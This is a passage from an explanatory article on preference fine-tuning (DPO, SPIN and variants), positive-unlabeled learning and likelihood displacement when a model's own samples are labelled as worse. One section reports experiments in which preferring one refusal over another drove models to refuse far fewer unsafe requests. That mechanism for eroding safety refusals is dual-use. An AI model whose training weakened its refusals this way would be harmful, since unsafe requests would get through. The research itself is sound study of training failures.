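The second term needs known bad answers, and there are none. But the pool is a mixture, so the average over bad answers equals the average over the pool minus the part that comes from good answers:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_-[\ell(-g(y))] = \mathbb{E}_u[\ell(-g(y))] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(-g(y))]$$

Substituting this gives a risk that requires only demonstrations, samples and a value for α:

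$$R(g) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(g(y))] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(-g(y))] + \mathbb{E}_u[\ell(-g(y))]$$

The last term treats every sample as bad, as all-negative labelling does. The middle term subtracts the loss that the good samples wrongly contribute. Under SCAR, averages over the demonstrations and the pool give an unbiased estimate of the true risk.

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the formula becomes simpler when the loss is symmetric, meaning that $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is the same for every $z$. The zero-one loss, which just counts mistakes, is symmetric. If the constant is 1, the risk becomes

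$$R(g) = 2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[\ell(g(y))] + \mathbb{E}_u[\ell(-g(y))] - \alpha$$

A developer can then label every model sample negative, as long as they weight the demonstrations by 2α. At α = 0.5 that weight is 1, so labelling every sample negative and weighting the two sets equally is correct for this kind of loss.

Losses without the symmetry add an extra penalty that grows with α. Du Plessis and colleagues compared the hinge loss, which is convex and very common but not symmetric, with the symmetric ramp loss on pairs of handwritten digits. When α was 0.9, the classifiers trained with the hinge loss called everything positive, so they misclassified about 9.9% of cases for every pair, roughly the share of negatives. Those trained with the ramp loss misclassified between 1.4% and 8.9%, depending on the pair.

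Symmetric losses that never go below zero are not convex, which makes them awkward to optimise. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) gets round this by applying different losses to the positives and the pool. The logistic loss used in DPO suits this approach, because for that loss $\ell(g) - \ell(-g)$ is just $-g$. The risk becomes

$$R(g) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_+[g(y)] + \mathbb{E}_u\big[\log(1 + e^{g(y)})\big]$$

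This works for simple models, but a flexible network can minimise the estimated risk by memorising which answers in a finite dataset are demonstrations, without learning anything useful. Suppose it scores each demonstration 20 and each sample −20. At α = 0.5 the estimated risk is about −10, although a true risk can never be negative. Raising the demonstrations' scores to 200 would lower the estimate to about −100, so training would reward memorisation without limit.

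Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, traced the problem to the part of the estimate that stands in for the loss on bad answers. That part must be zero or more in reality, so they prevented it from counting as less than zero:

$$\tilde R(g) = \alpha\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_+[\ell(g(y))] + \max\Big\{0,\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}_u[\ell(-g(y))] - \alpha\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_+[\ell(-g(y))]\Big\}$$

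The hats mark averages over the actual data. When the second part falls below zero on a batch, their algorithm takes a step that raises it, which undoes some of the memorisation. They tested this by training a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. Without the correction, the error on new digits was low at first but ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 labelled even and 50 labelled odd digits. The correction gave the lowest final error of the three. A language model with billions of parameters and a few thousand demonstrations can memorise far more easily than that small network, so it probably needs at least as much protection against memorisation.

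### Finding the class prior

Both corrections need α, but Elkan and Noto point out that the data alone cannot determine it when the positives and the pool come from separate sources, as demonstrations and model samples do. Some samples that look like demonstrations might still be bad answers. Identifying α therefore requires a further assumption, such as that good and bad answers never overlap, or that some recognisable group of answers is entirely good. In *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016) studied how to estimate α from positives and the pool, without labelled negatives.

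How accurate the estimate must be depends on α itself. In their 2014 analysis, du Plessis and colleagues showed that a wrong estimate $\hat\alpha$ has the same effect as training a fully labelled classifier for a population in which the share of positives is

$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{2\hat\alpha - \alpha}{2\hat\alpha - 2\alpha + 1}$$

If α is 0.9 and the developer guesses 0.8, the effective share is 0.875, which hardly matters. If α is 0.2 and the guess is 0.1, the effective share is zero and the classifier learns to reject everything. Any estimate of half the true value or less fails in this way. (The formula applies to symmetric losses.)

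For a language model, α also differs from prompt to prompt and changes during training. A developer can still roughly estimate it by reading a random set of samples and counting the good ones. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) builds the PU correction into the DPO loss and uses a separate class prior for each kind of medical finding.

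### Comparing answers in pairs

For training on pairs, as in DPO, the natural measure of success is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random good answer outranks a random bad one, with ties counted as half. All-negative pairs measure something slightly different, namely how often a demonstration outranks a random sample. Under SCAR, the sample is itself good with probability α, and the demonstration then wins half the time. Otherwise the sample is bad and the demonstration wins with probability AUC. So

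$$\Pr(\text{demonstration outranks sample}) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{AUC}$$

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) derives this formula and uses it in reverse to recover the true AUC from positive-unlabeled data. As long as α is below 1, the two sides of the formula increase together, so the ranking that does best when every model sample is treated as negative also does best at separating good answers from bad. The mislabelled pairs still weaken the signal. With α = 0.9, even a perfect ranking puts demonstrations first in only 55% of pairs. Out of seventy pairs, that is 38.5 on average, compared with 35 for guessing, so a small dataset could easily hide the difference.

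Jain and colleagues also allow for bad demonstrations. If a share $d$ of the demonstrations is good, the probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + (d - \alpha)\left(\text{AUC} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The signal now depends on how much better the demonstrations are than the samples. If the model improves until α exceeds $d$, the sign flips, and the ranking that best fits the labels puts bad answers above good ones. Since all-negative labelling never checks the quality of a sample, nothing in the procedure would reveal that this had happened. (Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, take the opposite approach to PU imitation and treat the demonstrations as the unlabeled pool.)

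These results concern a loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs. Training needs a smooth loss, and Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, worked out when the result carries over. For clean demonstrations, their theorem reduces to

$$R_{\text{pairs}}(g) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{true}}(g) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim p_+}\big[\ell(g(y)-g(y')) + \ell(g(y')-g(y))\big]$$

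where $R_{\text{true}}$ is the risk on pairs of one good and one bad answer. The extra term comes from pairs in which both answers are good. If the loss is symmetric, the bracket is a constant and has no effect on training. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the result and adds that, with such a loss, one can treat the corrupted labels as clean without knowing the class prior.

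The logistic loss in DPO is not symmetric. Its bracket is about 1.39 when two good answers have equal scores and about 4.04 when their scores differ by 4, so the loss penalises any difference between good answers' scores. This does not harm a fully flexible model's ranking, because the ideal score is still the log density ratio, which under SCAR puts good answers above bad ones. But if a model cannot represent the ideal score, a scoring rule that separates good from bad answers less well may achieve a lower loss by giving the good answers more similar scores.

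The two kinds of loss also weight badly ranked pairs differently. If a sample's implicit reward is 4 points above the demonstration's, the logistic loss gives that pair's gradient a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$, is symmetric and gives the same pair a weight of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a pair with equal rewards. If the model's ranking is any good, many of the samples it ranks above demonstrations really are good. DPO gives the pairs containing those samples the most weight, while the sigmoid loss gives most of them little.

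In their experiments, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that symmetric losses did significantly better than many common alternatives when labels were corrupted. However, the probability that an example is positive can't be recovered from the scores a symmetric loss produces. SPIN needs that information because its theorems require the implicit reward to equal the log density ratio. A developer who replaced the logistic loss with a symmetric one would be better protected against mislabelled pairs, but could no longer use the argument that training recovers the demonstrator's distribution.

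Another option, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues attribute to earlier work, is to keep a convex loss, estimate α and subtract the extra term. For language models, this would require pairs of good answers to the same prompt, but SPIN's dataset had only one demonstration per prompt.

### When demonstrations share a style

So far, every result that rescues the all-negative rule has depended on SCAR. Demonstrations usually break it, because the people or models that write them have habits. Suppose the good answers to a prompt fall into two groups. Group G1 is in the demonstrator's style, and group G2 is equally good but in another style. All the demonstrations are in G1. The model's samples are 10% G1, 50% G2 and 40% bad. An ideal discriminator, trained on equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, gives these scores:

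| Kind of answer | Share of demonstrations | Share of samples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, good and in the demonstrator's style | 100% | 10% | 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91 |
| G2, equally good in another style | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Bad | 0% | 40% | 0 |

The discriminator correctly identifies every answer's source, but its scores do not separate G2 from the bad answers at all. More data would not help, because these are already the ideal scores.

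The PU corrections do not solve the problem either. The true α in this example is 0.6, but a method that estimates it from the overlap between demonstrations and samples would return 0.1, because only G1 overlaps. Even with the correct α, the corrected logistic risk attributes all 60% of the good samples to G1. The risk then falls without limit as the score of G1 rises, and minimizing it still lowers the scores of G2 and the bad answers. The non-negative version stops lowering scores when its second part reaches zero, but it stops for both G2 and the bad answers.

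The pairwise formula does give developers a way to notice the failure. Under SCAR, a demonstration outranks a random sample with probability at most $1 - \alpha/2$. That limit is 0.70 in the example, but the ideal discriminator ranks the demonstration first 95% of the time. A developer who read some samples and found about 60% of them good would know that the discriminator was detecting something other than quality. The two discriminators that Wiliński and colleagues trained ranked demonstrations first about 83% and 91% of the time. If SCAR held, at most 34% and 18% of the samples, respectively, could have been good by the demonstrator's standard. That is possible, since a much stronger model wrote the demonstrations, but a difference in style would produce the same numbers.

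Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) study this kind of bias in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. They argue that most real PU data violate SCAR, because people label the positives that are easiest to obtain or most obvious. They replace the constant $c$ with a propensity score $e(y)$, the probability that a particular positive receives a label given its features. If the propensity scores are known, each labelled example can count as $1/e(y)$ positives. A labelled good answer with a propensity of 0.1 would count as ten positives, and the total weight on the negatives would fall by nine to compensate.

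For G2 the propensity is zero, so there is no labelled example to reweight. A small positive propensity may not help either if the dataset is small. If 2% of the user's emails were in the G2 style, a random set of seven would contain none of them about 87% of the time.

Usually the propensity is not known either. Bekker and colleagues explain that if any example may have any propensity, it is impossible to tell whether an example lacks a label because it is bad or because positives of its kind rarely get one. Their solution is to assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features. One might assume, for instance, that tone and length determine which good emails get written as demonstrations, and then compare only emails of similar tone and length. But a group of emails with no demonstrations in it would still provide nothing to compare. (*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled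 data via threshold calibration* describes most existing methods as relying either on estimated propensities or on overly restrictive assumptions.)

Some selection biases preserve the ranking. Bekker and Davis give a proof for the case in which examples that are more clearly positive are more likely to be labelled. The scores are then too low, but in the right order. This case could describe a user who demonstrates only their best emails, but it doesn't describe G1 and G2, which are equally good and differ only in style.

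### When the model cannot copy the demonstrator

In the G1/G2 example, exact training would still leave the model giving good answers, because the model could move all its probability to G1. *Against mimicry* (2015), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes a case in which the learner cannot match the demonstrations. A person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. Christiano points out that, by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

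Suppose the robot starts by stacking slowly in half its attempts and failing in the other half. Failures make up 5% of the demonstrations and 50% of the robot's attempts, so the discriminator scores them 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. Slow stacking never appears in the demonstrations, so it scores 0. A robot trained towards the higher score would stop stacking slowly, which is the only way it can succeed. Christiano observes that the user wants the robot to do something the human never does.

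In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano gives a milder example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot learn to do. A classifier may then identify the human by the star alone, and an agent trained to chase stars may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score without them. Christiano suggests that the human look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars, and retrain the classifier on the new demonstrations.

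These cases can apply to a language model even though it can produce any text, because it may lack what the demonstrator knows. Suppose the user's emails mention meeting dates that are not in the prompts. The model's best option is to leave the date blank or ask for it. The user has never written an email with a blank, so every such draft is a clear negative in training. A draft with an invented date looks much more like the user's own. The growth forecast for Horsham in SPIN's output fits this pattern, although one example does not establish that the negatives caused it.

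### What counts as a mislabelled answer

The two views agree more than their supporters' language suggests. Under SCAR, the two have the same target, and if data and optimisation are ideal, the labels on good samples do no lasting damage. Even without SCAR, the mathematics of the first view is correct. If the model can match the demonstrator, exact training at a suitable β removes G2, because the demonstrator never gives such answers.

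The remaining disagreement is about whether removing G2 is a mistake. If the user wants emails that sound like their own, the demonstrator's distribution is the right target and G2 is correctly labeled negative. If the developer wants a generally useful assistant and picked one set of demonstrations because it was available, the labels on G2 are false negatives, and perfect optimisation would make their effect worse. PU theory can't be used to determine which case applies, because that depends on what the developer wants rather than on the data.

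It does imply that anyone who wants to keep G2 needs information from outside the demonstrations. Reading a few samples would often be enough to discover the problem. If half of the user's seventy drafts were in G2, the chance that ten drafts picked at random would include none from G2 is less than one in a thousand. The drafts the user accepted could then be added to the demonstrations as positives, though someone would again have to judge the model's answers.

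## The third view: pushing samples down moves probability to answers nobody labelled

On the third view, training could do harm even if every label were right, with each of the user's seven emails really better than all ten drafts paired with it. The objection from PU learning would not apply in that case. But the loss controls only how a demonstration compares with a sample, so probability that leaves either of them can go to an answer nobody has labelled.

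Suppose that on some prompt the model gives the demonstration 4% of the time and the sample 16%. The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio between these two probabilities changes, so it is the same whether both end up at 16% or both end up at 1%. All other answers together start with 80% of the probability, and they end with 68% in the first case and 98% in the second.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the probability of preferred answers while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

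Lowering the sample's probability is also the easier way to reduce the loss, because the demonstration's probability can never exceed one, while the log of the sample's probability can fall without limit. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with ranked answers. Under DPO, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, so answers outside the data became more likely overall. They ran 100 passes over this small dataset, so the result shows the eventual effect of the loss and is weaker evidence about an ordinary run of one or two passes.

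### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give one account of where the lost probability goes. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If one step of training lowers the log-probability of candidate $k$, the logits change (at a step size of one) by

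$$\Delta z_i = p_i \;\text{ for } i \neq k, \qquad \Delta z_k = p_k - 1$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$ before the step. Every other candidate's logit rises, but by an amount equal to its own probability, so the likeliest candidates rise most. Here is the effect on four candidates:

| Candidate | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
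| B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by about 4 percentage points, yet A gains 11. The other 7 come from B and C, which the training step did not target. Pushing down A instead spreads the probability more evenly. Ren and Sutherland call the pattern in the middle column the squeezing effect. They show that the most likely remaining candidate always gains, and that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the rejected candidate was already unlikely.

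The effect of all-negative labelling therefore depends on where its samples come from. A fresh sample is A 60% of the time and D 5%, and the average push over fresh samples is zero, as in the argument for the first view. But if the samples came from an older model with probabilities $q_i$, the average change to each logit is $p_i - q_i$. As with momentum, candidates that have become more likely since then gain further, and those that have become less likely lose further. Suppose the older model gave A 30% of the time and D 35%, with B and C as in the table. One average step on its samples moves the current model's probabilities for A, B, C and D to about 0.68, 0.21, 0.08 and 0.03.

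This may be part of why Alami and colleagues got better results when they drew SPIN's losers from the last two models. The extra push seems to have helped them, but it would be just as strong if the previous round had moved the model in a bad direction.

Fresh samples also go stale within a round. SPIN generates its samples once and then trains on them for two passes, and at β = 0.1 the loss keeps pushing a sample down almost as hard as the sample becomes less likely. By the end of a round, training may be pushing down answers the model would hardly ever give.

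### What happens to similar answers

Ren and Sutherland tested their account on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts, including paraphrases by ChatGPT that never appeared in training. Under DPO, nearly all of these answers became less likely. Paraphrases of the rejected answer fell more slowly than the rejected answer itself. Paraphrases of the preferred answer fell more slowly still, but faster than the preferred answer, which training pushed up directly.

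So when training changes the probability of a labelled answer, the probability of similar answers moves in the same direction. If a good draft to the supervisor is used as a negative, other good drafts with similar wording will probably become less likely too. This also happens with positive training. During SFT, an answer to one training prompt steadily became more likely as an answer to other training prompts, and Ren and Sutherland suggest this explains some hallucinations.

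To find where the probability had gone, they looked at each position in the preferred answer and recorded the model's most likely next token there. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes of DPO, faster than SFT had raised that of the preferred answers themselves, from −130 to −90. DPO was moving probability to the tokens the model already ranked highest, whether or not they were good.

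They then tried including the rejected answers in SFT before running DPO. This makes the rejected answers more likely, so pushing them down later causes less squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained one, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

These experiments used fixed datasets of answers written by other models or people, so many of the rejected answers were unlikely from the start. Ren and Sutherland include SPIN among the methods that partly avoid the problem, because its rejected answers come from the model itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) studies models that handle images as well as text. It also attributes the squeezing to an unregulated push on "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already tells apart from the preferred ones,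 and not to preference training itself.

### Why preferring one refusal to another can reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing effect cannot explain displacement in the simple model that Ren and Sutherland analyse. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, and in that model the two side effects cancel. Suppose the data prefer C to D in the table above. Pushing C up adds 1 to its logit and subtracts $p_i$ from every logit, while pushing D down subtracts 1 from its logit and adds $p_i$ back to every logit. The net change is +1 for C and −1 for D. The probabilities of A, B, C and D become 0.53, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.02, so C's probability more than doubles and A's falls.

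The objection is convincing for a single token. But in a long answer, the demonstration and the sample soon diverge, so the upward and downward pushes act on tokens that follow different text. Their side effects may not cancel, and Ren and Sutherland say the effect becomes more complicated in full answers.

Razin and colleagues propose a different cause, which operates even with one prompt and one-word answers. A model condenses the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and has a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. The logit of $z$ is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Apart from a shift common to all the other tokens, the log-probability of any such token $z$ then changes in proportion to

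$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-} \rangle$$

When the two tokens are similar, subtraction removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point somewhere quite different. Suppose "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (2, 1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0). Preferring "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction (−1, −1). A step of size one then changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +1. If their probabilities were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they become about 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to about 126, as the loss requires, and the model now says "Yes" almost half the time. (Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps "No", so this example exaggerates the fall.)

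Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

For longer answers, their analysis leads to a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^{+}$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred answer and $H^{-}$ the sum along the rejected one. Then

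$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^{+}, H^{-} \rangle - \lVert H^{+} \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. To test this, the researchers sorted the pairs in a dataset by score and trained separately on groups of 512 taken from five points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict these changes.

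The score depends heavily on length. If all hidden embeddings were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of $m$ tokens and a rejected one of $n$ tokens would score $m(n-m)$. A preferred email of 60 tokens paired with a rejected draft of 200 would score 8,400, and reversing the labels would give −28,000. Real embeddings differ, but their inner products are nearly always positive, and Razin and colleagues found that in high-scoring pairs the rejected text was often the longer one. A user who demonstrates short emails to a model that writes long ones would produce such pairs.

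In another experiment, they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model and labelled a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. If both answers were of the same type, a separate reward model chose between them. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Although no pair favoured a non-refusal over a refusal, DPO reduced the share of training requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share that the smaller Gemma-2B-IT refused from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests.

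All-negative labelling would produce many such pairs if the demonstrations included refusals and the model already refused well. As the model improves, more of its samples resemble the demonstrations, and this theory predicts the most displacement for those pairs. In the experiment, however, both answers came from the model. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labelled answers from a range of other models, refusals did not fall and the preferred answers became more likely. An all-negative pair has one answer from outside and one from the model, so it lies somewhere between these two cases.

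### Displacement in self-play

SPIN provides more direct evidence because it always treats the model's own samples as the rejected answers. Wang and colleagues found that the demonstrations' implicit rewards fell during SPIN's first round. The gap between demonstrations and samples still widened, but only because the samples' rewards fell faster. This is likelihood displacement, so generating the rejected samples from the current model does not prevent it.

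*Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports a related mismatch in the following round. The demonstrations had higher implicit rewards than the samples but lower log-probabilities, so the model remained more likely to produce the samples. The reward measures how much an answer's log-probability has changed since the start of the round, so a demonstration that starts out much less likely than a sample can earn a higher reward and still be less likely. In nearly half the cases, the answer with the higher reward had the lower log-probability. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because even if a model matched the demonstrator perfectly, its samples would be likelier than the demonstrations about half the time.

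Both papers also argue that SPIN's training signal vanishes as the samples improve. If a sample is identical to its demonstration, the loss on that pair is the same for every model. But identical texts are much rarer than matching distributions, and Chen and colleagues proved that when only the distributions match, the pairs still penalise any departure from the demonstrator. A more plausible worry is that the signal becomes small compared with the noise from a finite set of samples.

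The method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, called T-SPIN, adds a third answer $y_0$, sampled from the model before any self-play. The latest sample $y'$ must lose to the demonstration $y$ but beat $y_0$. T-SPIN also drops the reference model, so that the loss compares log-probabilities directly. At its default settings the loss on each triplet is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) - 0.1\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

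The extra comparison still provides a signal once the samples are as good as the demonstrations, because the original model's answers don't change. It also relies on the assumption that each new sample is better than an old one, and again nobody reads the samples to check.

The experiments started from the same Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues used. SPIN's average score over ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14 in the third round and ended at 40.62 after five. T-SPIN's average rose in every round and ended at 43.47. Without the third answer it reached 41.79, so including that answer accounts for more than half of T-SPIN's lead over SPIN. Two benchmarks, one of school mathematics and one of instruction-following, contributed 4.3 points of T-SPIN's 4.9-point improvement.

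Dropping the reference model has a theoretical cost. The best score for an answer is still the log of its density ratio, but T-SPIN sets the log-probability itself equal to that score. Leaving aside the smaller second term, exact training would give

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{dem}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

If the model already matched a demonstrator who splits 60/40 between two answers, another round of training to the exact optimum would move it to 50/50, and the round after that would move it back to 60/40. Practical runs stop well short of the exact optimum, as they do with SPIN, but the argument that training recovers the demonstrator's distribution no longer applies.

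SPACE, the method of Wang and colleagues, keeps that argument. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, the technique in which Goodfellow found that fresh negatives cancel, and treats the model's own samples as the noise. With one sample per demonstration, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\rho_\theta(y)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\log\rho_\theta(y')\big)$$

where $\rho_\theta$ is the factor by which the probability of an answer has changed since the start of the round. Each answer now has its own term. Suppose a demonstration falls to a quarter of its earlier probability and a sample to a sixteenth. SPIN's loss at β = 0.1 improves from 0.69 to 0.63. The SPACE loss worsens from 1.39 to 1.67, because the penalty on the demonstration outweighs the most that pushing down the sample could ever gain. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the demonstration cannot fall below a third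 of its earlier probability.

Under SPACE, the demonstrations' rewards rose during training. SPACE raised Mistral-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 48.42 to 52.43 in five rounds. With SPIN, the average peaked at 49.33 and ended at 48.57, barely above its starting point. More passes over the first round's samples did not match the gain from generating new ones, which fits the distinction between fresh and stale samples.

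One of the SPACE results counts against a strong form of the third view. Wang and colleagues also trained with three and seven samples per demonstration, adjusting the loss to the new ratio. If pushing samples down were harmful in itself, more samples should have made the model worse. After three rounds, the averages for one, three and seven samples were 51.83, 51.83 and 51.75. The harm seems to depend on how the loss treats the samples more than on how many there are. (Largely the same researchers developed T-SPIN and SPACE, and they ran the SPIN baselines themselves.)

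### Losses that limit the push

Other researchers have changed DPO itself. The bounded loss of Cho and colleagues, called BDPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability under the trained model with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Even if the rejected answer disappears completely, the mixture stays at $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$, so lowering that answer's probability can reduce the loss only so far. To reduce it further, training has to raise the probability of the preferred answer. As long as the loss never increases, the preferred answer therefore keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, which is half at the recommended λ = 0.5. The proof covers only a single pair. When a network trains on many pairs, the total loss can fall even though the loss on some of them rises.

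On IFEval, which tests whether models follow checkable instructions, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 74.28 with BDPO, 72.73 with DPO, and 73.53 with DPO plus an SFT term. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so gaps of this size may partly reflect chance. BDPO also has a theoretical drawback under all-negative labelling, where the preferred answer is always a demonstration. DPO does not specify where the rejected answer's probability goes, but BDPO's loss for a single pair is lowest when the preferred answer has all the probability, so a model trained to the optimum could only repeat the user's seven emails.

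In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace displacement to the penalty behind DPO. The KL penalty is the average of $f(\rho) = \rho \log \rho$ over the reference model's answers, where ρ is an answer's new probability divided by its original one. This function is lowest at ρ = 1/e, or about 0.37. That does no harm in the full penalty, because all answers cannot fall to 37% of their original probability at once. But the DPO loss involves only the answers in the data, and Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also corresponds to a problem in which the penalty covers only those answers. If some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward, the solution to that problem cuts every answer in the data to 37% of its original probability or less.

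They therefore look for penalties whose lowest point is at ρ = 1 or above, and choose $f(\rho) = (\log \rho)^2/2$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces the implicit reward $\beta \log \rho$ with

$$\frac{\beta \log \rho}{\rho}$$

When a preferred answer falls to half its original probability, the effective β doubles, so the loss resists any further fall. The new loss also approaches zero much sooner. At β = 0.01, the value in the paper's experiments, the loss on a pair drops from 0.69 to 0.01 once the rejected answer has fallen to 1% of its original probability, even if the preferred answer has not moved. Under DPO, the odds between the two answers must change by a factor of about $e^{460}$ for the same drop.

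Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. After one pass over the data, the DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons with the original model, but after four passes it won only 34.7%. The SquaredPO model won 50.8% and 51.0%. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO therefore protected well against over-training, but a win rate of 51% means the model had hardly improved. Preferred answers still became less likely on average, though by less than under DPO. The condition on the penalty is necessary for preventing displacement, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

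### Is displacement harmful?

Defenders of DPO can reply that a fall in the probability of one exact text means little, because the user wants emails in a certain style and doesn't need the note to the supervisor reproduced word for word. If that note becomes less likely while similar notes become more likely, the training has worked. Razin and colleagues accept much of this. Because DPO has improved many models in general use, they infer that displacement is often benign there and needs no remedy.

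The reply is weaker when few answers are acceptable. Razin and colleagues point out that in mathematics almost any displacement is catastrophic, because nearly all the other answers are wrong. SPIN's results on school mathematics are mixed. Chen and colleagues saw one of their largest gains there, but when Wang and colleagues ran SPIN starting from Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 37.68% to 40.26% in the third round and then fell to 34.70%.

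Pushing answers down may even have benefits that SFT lacks. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measures the effects of DPO's upward and downward pushes separately. The downward push had no clear effect on in-distribution behaviour, but later in training it shaped out-of-distribution behaviour. The paper suggests this may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

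A simpler reply is that developers can add an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the demonstrations. This prevented the drop in refusals in the refusal experiment, but the term's weight is hard to choose. At the common settings of β = 0.1 and an SFT weight of 1, DPO's upward pull on a preferred answer starts at 0.05 and shrinks as training proceeds, while the SFT term pulls with a constant strength of 1. Cho and colleagues found that the SFT term then dominated and pushed the preferred answers towards a probability of 100% in their long runs. With a much smaller weight, it no longer prevented displacement. The term also does nothing for good answers that nobody demonstrated. It keeps the probability of the seven emails from falling, but the drafts and anything resembling them still lose probability.

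Razin and colleagues found that filtering the data worked better than the SFT term. When they kept only the pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, DPO increased refusals. If every sample is labelled negative, such a filter might also remove some of the good drafts that were mislabelled, since a draft that closely resembles the user's own email is more likely to be good. But they kept just 5% of the pairs, which would leave three or four of the user's seventy, and refusals fell again when they kept more than 15%.

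## How often good outputs are marked as worse, and what that costs

As the model improves, more of its good outputs are marked as worse, but the harm this does is hard to measure without knowing which outputs were good. The first experiments therefore used games and robot simulators, where a program can check whether the agent completed its task.

### Successful episodes as negatives

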